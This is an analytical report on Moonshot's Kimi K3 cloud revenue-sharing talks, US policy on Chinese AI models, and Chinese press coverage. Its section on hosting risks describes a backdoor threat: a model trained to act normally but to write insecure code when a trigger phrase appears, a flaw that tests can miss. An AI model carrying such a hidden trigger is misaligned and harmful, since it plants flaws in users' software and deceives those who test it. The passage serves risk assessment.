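But "rule-setter" suggests that Moonshot is changing how the American market works, and its rule was already common there. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have always had to agree terms with the clouds that carry them, because a cloud cannot run a model without the weights. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models has since 2023 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Moonshot set a far lower threshold, but it is asking for something that American developers already get. According to Reuters, it was still negotiating the split, access to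 data and the checking of token counts in late August. A company in that position is a supplier with a contract, which is a stronger position than giving its model away but a weaker one than Tian described.

### "Irreplaceable value"

Global Times reports Liu's claim, the boldest in the article, that the cloud companies' willingness to negotiate revenue sharing "rather than simple one-way purchases, proves Kimi K3's irreplaceable value". Liu assumes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google could have bought K3 outright and chose a closer partnership because they wanted it so much.

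The licence requires a large host of K3 to sign an agreement, without fixing a price or other terms. The parties could have settled on a flat fee, but Moonshot asked for a share of revenue, as it reportedly had with other large users of the model. The form of the deal therefore mostly reflects what Moonshot wanted. A cloud company that wanted to sell K3 had to negotiate or do without it, and agreeing to a first conversation commits the company to very little.

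The revenue share that Liu treats as a sign of confidence could just as easily be a sign of caution, because it is also the safer arrangement for a cloud company that has doubts about a model. The company pays only when K3 brings in money, whereas it would owe a flat fee even if no customer used the model. Moonshot therefore bears part of the risk that demand will be weak or that Washington will intervene. If Microsoft had been certain that K3 was indispensable, it might have preferred to pay a fixed price and keep all the revenue above it.

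A weaker form of the claim has some merit. The cloud companies already carried Chinese models on easier terms, and they could have left K3 to Fireworks and other small hosts. They talked to Moonshot anyway, while the US government was threatening sanctions. Interconnected had warned in July that a contract would make such sanctions easier to apply. The companies must have expected enough customer demand for K3 to justify the trouble. Amazon's apparent decision to go ahead is better evidence of that expectation than the talks were.

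A cloud company can expect demand for K3 without considering it irreplaceable. Customers who could not get K3 could choose from many other models on the same platforms. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) shows that Bedrock was selling all three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by August 17, nine days before the Reuters story. Two days later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) announced a new model from Elon Musk's company for coding and office work, two of the main uses for K3. Google has its own Gemini models, and Microsoft has sold OpenAI's for years. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three OpenAI versions, outranked K3 in Artificial Analysis' tests and cost only about a tenth more per task.

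Liu also said that the three clouds have extremely strict standards for the models they accept. They may well test carefully for security and reliability, as large customers would expect. But Amazon added 18 open-weight models on a single day in December 2025, some small enough to run on a laptop, so a place in its broad catalogue does not show that Amazon considers a model special.

To show that K3 was irreplaceable, Liu would have needed evidence that a cloud provider was losing customers because it didn't offer K3, or was paying Moonshot much more than it pays comparable developers. Neither Global Times nor the later reports from China provide any.

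### Is K3 as good as the best American models?

Tian said that K3 delivers "industry-leading performance comparable to top-tier closed-source US AI models". This is the most defensible of the four claims. "Comparable" is fair if it allows for a small gap, but K3 leads the industry only on particular tasks.

K3's best result came in Arena.ai's test of building web interfaces, which shows people the work of two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers preferred K3 to the leading American models. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives K3 a rating of 1,678 and Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,634. Under the Elo system used for these ratings, a 44-point lead means that people would choose K3's work over Fable's about 56% of the time. K3 was the first open model to lead this ranking, but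 its margin was modest and the ranking covers only one kind of work.

Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese developers were only distilling American models, and that they might simply be very good at building their own. Arena's ranking can't show whether he is right, because voters see only the models' output, not how Moonshot trained K3.

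Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. The Decoder reports that K3 scored 57, behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis also found that K3 had a higher hallucination rate, meaning it more often gave false information as fact. A bank or law firm might care more about that than about the three-point gap, since its staff would have to check the answers.

Three paragraphs after Tian's claim, Global Times reported that Artificial Analysis had found K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It did not mention that the same tester had ranked two newer American models above K3. A reader who did not follow model releases would take Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for the best that Anthropic and OpenAI had.

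Moonshot was more careful than Tian, ranking K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, called the company's launch post "unusually candid", and handyai, in *Model Drop*, quotes Moonshot's admission of a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two American models.

K3 does a little better in the detailed results that Moonshot later published with the weights than this admission suggests. Excluding vision tests, Moonshot's model card has scores for both K3 and Fable 5 on 33 tests, and K3 leads on 13. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, it leads on 24 of 34. Many of the gaps are tiny. K3 beats Fable by 0.1 points on a test of spreadsheet work and loses by 0.2 on one version of a computer-use test. On a harder version of the computer-use test, Fable leads 66.1 to 58.3. Fable also leads 49.5 to 44.2 in legal research, while K3 does better at finding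 information on the web and following long sequences of banking procedures.

Moonshot chose which tests to include, and the models did not all run under the same conditions. For coding and other long tasks, a model works inside a "harness", a program that gives it tools and feeds results back to it. K3 often ran in Moonshot's own harness and its rivals in others, which can change the scores. Some of Fable's losses also stem from Anthropic's safety filters, which pass certain requests to a weaker model. Moonshot states that this happened on 35% of tasks in a test of very long programming jobs, which K3 won 42 to 35. That result is a poor guide to what Fable can do, though it may fairly reflect what customers would get if their work triggers the same filters.

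All of this describes the summer of 2026, and Moonshot released a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, compared models using Artificial Analysis' scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). By those scores, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on December 3 and about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Moonshot has therefore stayed close behind the American leaders, roughly where it was with K3 when Tian spoke.

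### The cost advantage

Liu said that K3's "prominent cost advantages" suit American companies that watch their spending. Whether K3 is cheap depends on what it is compared with. Gordon reported the prices below, which developers charged in July for a million tokens of output.

| Model | Developer | Price | K3's price compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | $50.00 | 30% as much |
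| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | $15.00 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (China) | $4.40 | 3.4 times as much |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek (China) | $0.87 | 17 times as much |

K3's input price is also 30% of Fable's, according to handyai, so a company that can accept slightly weaker results could cut its bill by more than half, unless K3 needs far more tokens for the same work. Technology specialist Alvin Graylin argued more generally to DW that for 98% of customers, a difference of 1 or 2% is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more.

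Those multiples don't fit K3. Fable costs about three times as much per token as K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol costs only about 10% more per task. A multiple of 10 to 20 is closer to the price gap between K3 and DeepSeek V4, so a very cost-conscious buyer who followed Graylin's reasoning might choose DeepSeek instead.

K3 was priced higher than any earlier Chinese model, a break with the low prices that had made such models popular. It cost about three times as much as Moonshot's previous model for input and nearly four times as much for output. The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* compares blended prices, which average the prices of the different kinds of token a customer pays for, and gives $2.30 per million tokens for K3, $1.40 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $0.90 for GLM-5.2. The cost advantage Liu describes is real for a company that would otherwise buy Fable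 but small for one that would buy GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company already using a Chinese model on Bedrock would pay more for K3.

These are also Moonshot's own prices, and a cloud company would set its own to cover computing and Moonshot's share. K3 is expensive to run. The download is 1.56 terabytes even though Moonshot stores most of the weights in a compressed four-bit format, and the AWS guide recommends specialised machines with high-end chips. Reuters described Moonshot's share as up to 30% of revenue from K3-related services, which sounds like a percentage of everything customers pay. The split was still under negotiation, so the clouds could have pushed for a percentage of what is left after costs. Suppose, for illustration, that customers pay a cloud $100 for K3 and the computing costs $60.

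| | 30% of gross revenue | 30% of what remains after computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $100 | $100 |
| Computing costs | $60 | $60 |
| Moonshot receives | $30 | $12 |
| The cloud keeps | $10 | $28 |

If computing costs take $60 of every $100 in revenue, 30% of gross revenue would give Moonshot two and a half times as much money as 30% of what is left after those costs. Under the gross version, Moonshot would take $30 of the remaining $40, and the cloud would earn nothing if computing costs rose to $70. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence of how good a deal Moonshot got from Amazon, even if the two companies did agree on 30%.

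The split could also affect whether K3 stays cheap. To keep $28 while paying Moonshot 30% of gross revenue, the cloud would have to charge about $126 for the same work. The same percentage increase on Moonshot's list prices would raise the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis' tests from $0.94 to about $1.18, more than GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04. A cloud might accept a thinner margin to attract customers, or run K3 more cheaply than this example assumes. But a larger share for Moonshot makes it harder for its partners to offer the low price that Liu gave as a reason for American companies to want K3.

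## Is there a rift between Washington and American industry?

In the summer of 2026, American officials and companies openly disagreed about Chinese AI models, mainly about whether Americans should stay free to use them. Officials also disagreed among themselves, as did companies. Global Times went further, claiming that commercial reality had discredited Washington's whole account of Chinese AI.

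### The case for a rift

The claim of a rift is most convincing for the week of July 20. Kratsios accused Moonshot of theft, and Bessent threatened sanctions. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In the same few days, Nvidia's chief executive, a group of 25 technology companies and nearly 200 start-ups argued publicly for keeping open models available. A month later, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were reportedly negotiating with the company the White House had accused, and in September Amazon apparently signed an agreement.

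Many American customers were also already using Chinese models. *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普：別封殺中國開源AI模型* (2026) (roughly, "Nearly 200 US start-ups write to Trump: don't block Chinese open-source AI"), an article on the Chinese-language Canadian news site 华侨网, cites OpenRouter data showing that Chinese models handled close to 60% of the tokens American companies used on its service. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many different models. People choose it to switch easily between models, often to save money, so the share across the whole economy is probably much lower.

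Some of the best evidence of American demand comes from Republican senator Tom Cotton, who is alarmed by it. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by Cotton's office, he cited an estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build applications on Chinese models. He also named two larger users: Airbnb, which has a chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the programming tool Cursor, which has a coding agent based on an earlier Kimi model.

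Cotton and Global Times therefore agreed that Chinese models were selling well in America. This weakens the rift claim, because a "market reality" can only contradict an official "narrative" if officials had denied it. Kratsios and Bessent said that Moonshot had stolen from an American company to build K3, not that K3 was poor or that nobody wanted it. A product made that way can still be good, cheap and popular. Amazon's decision to sell K3 is evidence of what its customers want, but not of how Moonshot trained the model.

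### What the start-ups asked for

Global Times relied heavily on the start-ups' appeal, placing Tian's remark about a "clear rift" directly after describing it. The Little Tech Association, a newly formed group, sent the letters to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on July 22, and The Next Web credits Politico with first reporting them. The signatories included Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Proton, a privacy company based in Switzerland, so "American start-ups" is a slightly loose description of the group.

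The Chinese technology site IT之家 printed one of the longer extracts from the founders' statement in *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026) (roughly, "200 Silicon Valley start-ups jointly oppose a White House ban on Chinese open-source AI models"). The founders wrote that American leadership required both excellent open models made in the United States and continued access to open models from elsewhere. They argued that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading, because companies in other countries would keep using them. A ban would only raise costs for American start-ups and protect their large competitors, they said, calling this a "tax on intelligence". They named Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3 as models that Americans should be able to use.

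The founders wanted targeted safeguards rather than a broad ban, but they did not ask the government to leave Chinese developers alone. The association's executive director, Harry Godfrey, asked policymakers to use a "scalpel rather than sledgehammer". Penalties for one company that had demonstrably stolen from another might well fit that description. The founders would presumably have objected if the penalties also made K3 unavailable, but they would have been objecting to the remedy, which leaves open whether Moonshot did anything wrong.

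Money was an obvious motive. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* describes many young companies as dependent on Chinese models. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business at once by forcing them to buy from expensive suppliers such as Anthropic. He was probably exaggerating, since some would have found another open model, but Axios reported in July that powerful American alternatives were limited.

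The Chinese-language Global Times covered the appeal within two days, in 环球网's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026; roughly, "US start-ups write to the president, insist on using Chinese models and oppose an AI ban"). The English edition used the appeal 40 days after it was made, in a story about cloud contracts. The founders were responding to reports of a possible ban and could not have been commenting on the cloud talks, which nobody had yet reported. Their letter is good evidence that part of the industry opposed part of what Washington was considering. It also shows founders and officials using the same goal, American leadership, to argue for different policies.

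### Which companies defended Chinese models?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the clearest defence of using Chinese models. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that he said in a July 21 interview that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," he said. He also defended distillation, calling it "fundamental to intelligence", according to Webull.

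Three days later Huang posted on X for the first time, to share an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among the signatories, including Microsoft and the defence contractor Palantir. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also shared the letter, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft, one of the three cloud companies in the K3 talks, had therefore publicly defended open-weight models a month before Reuters reported the talks. But the letter was about open-weight models in general, so a company could sign it while hoping that American ones would win.

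Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, was more direct about Chinese models, telling Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese competition might bring prices down. Forlini was sceptical of the high-minded arguments about democracy and American leadership, and pointed out that everyone speaking up had a business interest in preventing a ban.

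| Company | Public position in July | Business interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed a ban | Open models bring more customers for its chips |
| Microsoft | Signed the open letter | Earns money by hosting other developers' models |
| Replit | Signed the letter and opposed a ban | Cheaper models that it can customise |
| OpenAI | Signed a later, longer version of the letter | Less government control over which models it may offer, though K3 competes with its own |
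| Anthropic | Did not sign, but opposed a ban | Sells closed models that compete with K3 |

A business interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and it partly supports Global Times's claim, which was about commercial incentives. But it undermines Tian's contrast between political narratives and "industrial rationality", because Nvidia was being rational about selling chips and Anthropic could be just as rational in wanting the opposite policy.

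Anthropic fits the rift claim least well, because it was both the alleged victim and an early source of the complaint. Webull repeats a report that Anthropic had traced 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot earlier in the year. That would be about a fifth of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers in February. The exchanges predate Fable's release, so they suggest that Moonshot distilled earlier Claude models but cannot show that it distilled Fable.

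After some pressure to take a position, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a blog post late on July 27. He opposed a ban on open-source models as protectionist and ineffective. But he said he cared more about limiting chip exports to China, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, and testing all powerful models for safety, whether open or closed. He also rejected the open letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than it helps hackers, and thought the reverse at least as likely.

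Amodei therefore agreed with Huang about a ban and with Kratsios about distillation. OpenAI's position was less clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that "having more models is a good thing", and told Bloomberg it was too early to know whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he said it was "definitely a technical issue". Brockman was also a top Trump donor who had given $26 million to the president's political fund-raising group MAGA Inc., so he is not a clear example of industry opposing Washington.

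Some people accused the big labs of saying one thing in public and another in private. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "the leading closed labs" wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) also cites an unnamed source close to the administration, who said that leading labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese models, and Amodei's post clearly opposes a ban. An anonymous source is not enough to show that either man misled the public. But if the source was right, some of the pressure for restrictions came from American industry.

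The strongest challenge to the official account came from AI researchers, who doubted the timing. Fable returned to public use on July 1, and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said distillation alone could not produce a model of K3's quality in so short a time, and Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, made a similar point. Their argument, like Dean Ball's concession, counts against calling K3 a mere copy of Fable. It is weaker against Kratsios's narrower charge, since a developer can add another model's answers late in training. Moonshot could also have had more than 15 days, because Fable was on sale in June before the administration effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw it.

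### Was there one Washington narrative?

Officials did not agree on what to do about Chinese models either. Kratsios defended legitimate distillation in the same post that accused Moonshot, and Bessent tied his threat to attacks that "cross the line into IP theft". In *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a new position that would let the administration punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open models generally. That is close to the targeted measures the start-ups requested.

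Other officials had wanted to go much further. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List and circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would in practice have discouraged American companies from using these models. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation stopped all of these plans. Sriram Krishnan, one of the most prominent of those officials, had left the White House by July 2026, and Axios' sources thought the advocates of restrictions were gaining influence.

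The two sides in the rift claim correspond poorly to real groups. Sacks, for example, shared the officials' fear of China and the start-ups' dislike of restrictions. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he found K3's success "concerning" and warned that the United States might lose the AI race to China, but concluded that Washington should regulate AI less.

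The government also held off on restrictions that one of its own committees had approved. Citing Reuters, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a committee of several government departments had agreed the year before to add DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had not listed them because it did not want more friction with Beijing. What officials said about Chinese companies certainly differed from how the government treated them, but diplomacy caused that gap, and American demand for Chinese AI seems to have had little to do with it. The case weakens Global Times's version of the rift claim but supports a different criticism, that Washington did not act on its own assessment of the danger.

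### Is it safe for an American cloud to host K3?

The debate over hosting covers several different risks, and moving K3 to American servers deals with only some of them.

The most familiar worry is that customers' data will end up in China. This is a serious concern for anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own service, because their prompts go to Moonshot, but much less so if Amazon runs the model. The weights are numbers and cannot send data to Beijing by themselves. Amazon's software passes the prompt to the model and returns the answer to the customer, all on machines that Amazon controls. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI* reports that Huang considers the idea of backdoors connected to China a misconception, and he is mostly right about how the weights work.

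An AI agent can browse the web or run programs if its operator gives it those tools, so the operator has to control which outside addresses it can reach. A revenue-sharing contract could also create a connection to Moonshot that the weights do not. When Reuters reported on the talks, Moonshot and the cloud companies had not agreed on data access or how to audit tokens. Moonshot could be paid correctly from a token count without seeing what customers wrote, but the contract would determine whether it receives only that count.

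A different kind of backdoor would work on any server. A developer could train a model to behave normally almost all the time but write insecure code when a certain phrase or situation appears. No data would have to leave the United States, because the customer would install the faulty code. Huang also has a partial answer to this risk, having argued in the Axios interview that openness makes AI safer because outside researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and build defences. They can test an open model more freely than a closed one, but tests can easily miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

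The risk of hidden flaws makes the defence industry a special case. Cotton's letter expressed particular concern that large defence contractors were writing software with Cursor's tools. A hidden flaw in that software could do far more damage than one in Airbnb's chatbot. The sources who described government discussions to Axios spoke of highlighting "potential" backdoors. That is a reason to test K3 carefully, but it is not a finding that Moonshot had planted one.

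Criminals might also use K3 for hacking. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says K3 and similar Chinese models worry security officials because they are good at programming, cheap and free to download, and have few guardrails. In a joint evaluation released on July 23, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes found that K3 was significantly worse at cyber tasks than other frontier models. That made K3 less dangerous than its general test scores suggested, though a weaker model with few restrictions can still help an unskilled attacker.

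Keeping K3 off Amazon's platform would do little to reduce this risk, because a capable attacker can download the weights or use another host. Amazon can filter requests and close the accounts of customers who abuse the model, which nobody can do when someone runs K3 on private machines. For this risk, a large American cloud is probably one of the safer places to host K3.

The last concern, about money and influence, applies wherever the servers are. VOA had worried that Moonshot would gain income and customers. Cotton wanted other countries to build on American models so that the United States could set standards and create "dependencies". A revenue share makes the financial objection stronger than it was for DeepSeek's models, which Amazon could host without paying DeepSeek. Someone with this concern would oppose the K3 deal even if every test showed the model was harmless.

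The White House had considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials dropped it, along with other plans, before K3 appeared. The rule would have let cloud companies sell K3 but made them pay if they misjudged the risk, which would have tested their confidence in the model better than early negotiations did.

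### What Washington did after August

The threatened blacklisting of Moonshot had apparently not happened as of December 5, 2026. Schwartz described discussions about adding the company to the Entity List as preliminary in July, and no listing appears to have been publicly announced since. Axios wrote that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a company's models without a licence. The list's legal effect is narrower than that, but cautious corporate lawyers may still advise against using the models without a licence.

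The lack of a listing counts against at least the dramatic version of the rift claim. Amazon could sell K3 without defying an order, because Washington had not issued one. But Amazon accepted the risk of later sanctions, which supports the more modest claim that commercial demand outweighed official threats.

Washington acted on chips instead, announcing a rule in November to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported in the same week that Moonshot had abandoned a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Moonshot's quick decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market was moving ahead regardless of Washington.

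The Indonesian deal also makes part of Kratsios's July accusation more plausible. He said Moonshot was using Blackwell chips in Thailand, and the deal shows that Moonshot was at least willing to look for such chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It doesn't prove what happened in Thailand, or that Moonshot broke the law, since the government would hardly have needed a new rule if the old ones had clearly forbidden this kind of access.

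The rule may have made American clouds more important to Moonshot. The company was already short of computers in July, and losing a source of chips makes it harder to serve customers itself, whereas Amazon supplies its own chips when it hosts K3. The rule makes it harder for Moonshot to get computing power but apparently leaves Americans free to buy its models. Amodei had asked for much the same in July, when he opposed a ban and wanted tighter limits on chips.

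Nvidia had more reason to object to controls on chips, but Huang was disagreeing with the proposal to ban Chinese models when Stan reported Kratsios's chip allegation in July under a summary that ended "Nvidia's boss disagrees". Huang had given his interview the day before Kratsios posted, so he could not have been answering the charge about Moonshot's servers. The day after the post, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's export bureau was investigating possible violations involving Blackwell chips.

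Huang had disputed the broader claim that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China at all. A June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes his statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" alongside two smuggling cases that the Justice Department announced in December 2025 and March 2026.

On December 3 Huang changed his position before that committee, telling senators he now believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also said Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He discussed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation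 for allegedly diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang's admission weakened the claim of a rift, because the most prominent American defender of Chinese models had publicly contradicted officials on a question of fact and then came to agree with them. The admission does not establish that Moonshot bought smuggled chips. It concerned smuggling in general, and using a server in Thailand is different from smuggling one into China. Being wrong about smuggling in June also would not make Huang wrong about open models in July, since the two questions are separate.

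The senators did not treat the matter as a contest between government and industry. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit before national security and asked "why our government let him do that". She thought the Trump administration and Nvidia were too close.

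## How did other Chinese outlets tell the story?

Chinese business journalists mostly focused on the money in the cloud talks. Between August 26 and September 2, 2026, they asked how a company that gives away its model's weights could claim up to 30% of another company's sales, and whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google would pay. Global Times was unusual in making Washington the main subject. State ownership alone doesn't explain the difference, because one of the most sober business articles came from a state-run magazine.

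### The first reports

At 4:34 p.m. Beijing time on August 26, the web portal Sina carried a summary of the Reuters story, a few paragraphs long, by the commercial technology site IT之家. The headline translates roughly as "Moonshot reportedly in revenue-sharing talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over Kimi K3". The summary gives Moonshot's demand as 30%, where Reuters had "up to 30%". It also reports that the three cloud companies declined to comment and that Moonshot did not respond, which Global Times left out five days later. The summary does not mention the American accusations against Moonshot.

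Phoenix's news site followed 24 minutes later with *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026), roughly "China's rising AI star negotiates with US AI giants, wants 30% of revenue". Phoenix is hard to classify as state or commercial. Its website belongs to a company that sells advertising and has private shareholders, but China's state-owned Bauhinia Culture bought a large stake in the parent company in 2021.

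Phoenix's article has a touch of national pride. It begins with Chinese AI companies doing business on the American cloud giants' "turf", and it attributes Moonshot's confidence to K3's test results. But Phoenix calls how to divide the money the core difficulty. It also keeps much of the commercial background that Global Times cut, including Alibaba's backing, the planned share sale and the deals with smaller platforms.

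Phoenix also reports Bessent's blacklist threat, the distillation charge and Moonshot's denial, without saying who is right. It says officials accused Moonshot of "distilling" Fable, while Global Times used the harsher "stealing". Phoenix omits the charge about Nvidia chips, which Global Times included. Global Times, a party newspaper, therefore reported more of the accusations, though it surrounded them with rebuttals.

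The US edition of the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao published *月之暗面洽三大雲端巨頭 分潤最高30%* (2026; roughly, "Moonshot in talks with three cloud giants over a share of up to 30%") on August 27. The company behind that edition registered with the US Justice Department as a foreign agent in 2021. Sing Tao reported that Moonshot was pressing ahead despite American political pressure and was stressing its model's originality. Reuters had made the same contrast first, so the contrast does not show that Sing Tao was following a party line.

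China Economic Review, an English-language business publication, reported the talks to foreign readers without the rift claim. Its August 27 brief, *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), credits Reuters and keeps Reuters' wording, including the detail that the 30% figure matched what Moonshot had outlined for other large customers.

### Who needs whom more?

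China News Weekly is a magazine published by China News Service, the country's second state news agency. The Communist Party's United Front Work Department, which cultivates support for the party among groups outside it, has overseen the agency since 2018. The magazine is state media, but its article on the talks differs greatly from the one in Global Times.

Phoenix's site carried *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) on September 1, the day People's Daily Online reposted the Global Times article. The headline means roughly "Yang Zhilin wants to settle accounts with the American giants". 算账 can mean working out a bill or getting even with someone, and the article is almost entirely about the bill. According to a line under the headline, the final figure depends on which side needs the other more.

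China News Weekly covers both sides fairly. It compares the big cloud platforms to supermarkets for models, where customers can switch between models without moving any data. The platforms also earn money from storage, databases, networking and security, so a platform could give up part of its revenue from K3 and still profit if the model kept customers from leaving. K3 ranked third overall with Artificial Analysis and first in one of its tests of AI agents, which made it attractive to the platforms. But Moonshot needed them too, because few customers could run K3 themselves.

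The article's only expert is Guo Tao, whom it describes as an angel investor and AI specialist. Guo thought 30% was high for this kind of deal and more likely to be Moonshot's ceiling than the final figure. He expected Moonshot to have great difficulty getting it, because the large overseas clouds had the computers, sales channels and customers, and plenty of other models to choose from. Liu Gang had told Global Times that the talks proved K3's "irreplaceable value". Guo's reasoning is stronger because he considers what a cloud could do if it refused Moonshot's terms.

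The state magazine also reports that Chinese models are not rare on American clouds. This contradicts the claim by Tian Feng, the party newspaper's expert, that a K3 deal would be the first real purchasing test of Chinese models in the US market, although nothing suggests that the contradiction was deliberate.

China News Weekly gives a good account of the bargaining between companies, but it does not mention Bessent, Kratsios, distillation or the Nvidia chips. This is a serious omission, because the risk of US sanctions could affect whether a cloud provider signs and how much it offers.

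### Rent and taxes

On August 31, Tencent's technology news desk published the most detailed business analysis. Its headline, *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, means roughly "Kimi asks Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30% cut as open-source models start 'collecting rent overseas'". The financial news site Wallstreetcn and the portal NetEase republished it. NetEase's copy (2026) has the same headline and is timestamped 7:23 that evening. Tencent is a private company and one of Moonshot's backers, but the article doesn't mention the investment.

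Tencent's writers went beyond Reuters by checking which companies already offered K3. They counted more than ten, including the American firms Together AI, Fireworks, DigitalOcean, Modal and Baseten. The writers separated hosts that run K3 on their own machines from resellers that only forward requests to another company. Together AI had announced in late July that it would serve Kimi models from its own American infrastructure. DigitalOcean had chosen its own hardware, tuned its software for K3 and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks.

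American companies were already running K3 and selling it to customers after the White House had publicly accused its developer of theft. A month of sales by these smaller hosts is stronger evidence of commercial behaviour than early talks with larger ones, and Global Times could have made a better case with it than with most of what it printed. Tencent's writers, however, wanted to know how Moonshot had built a sales network abroad without paying for all the computers, and had no interest in using these facts against Washington.

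They also noticed that several hosts charged almost the same price as Moonshot. Independent companies with different costs might have set quite different prices for a model they could download. The writers found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the price, but thought the similarity showed that the company was closely involved with its hosts.

Even a clear revenue percentage may be hard to apply with a large cloud, a problem that Tencent's coverage explained better than Reuters had. Companies often sign discounted annual contracts that cover many services. If K3 is one small part of a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, Moonshot and the cloud have to agree on how much of the payment counts as revenue from K3. This difficulty makes Moonshot's demand for an audit easier to understand.

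They were also cautious about the 30%, calling it the highest price a developer could ask while its model was strong. They did not yet consider it an established "model tax", and said a cheaper model with an easier licence could weaken Moonshot's position within months. The alternatives they listed included Tencent's own Hy4 preview, which has a standard open-source licence with no revenue threshold. The comparison is relevant, but it also advertises a Tencent product.

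Another licence, for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, complicates the contrast between American fear and Chinese openness. If a company sells access to models, and it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months, it must pass a security review by Zhipu before using GLM-5.3 commercially. In practice, this applies to the world's largest clouds. Zhipu had therefore reserved the right to vet American companies that might host its model at a time when Washington was worried about the security of Chinese models.

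Two days later, the commercial technology site TMTPost ran an article by Niu Jinpeng, an outside columnist, with a headline that means roughly "Cloud giants Microsoft, Google and Amazon now have to pay Kimi a model tax!" The headline reads as though the clouds had already agreed to pay, but Niu says in the text that nobody can guarantee a deal. He probably drew on Tencent's article. Both articles suppose, in nearly the same words, that clouds sell $1 billion of Kimi services in a year and that Moonshot receives 20%, or $200 million.

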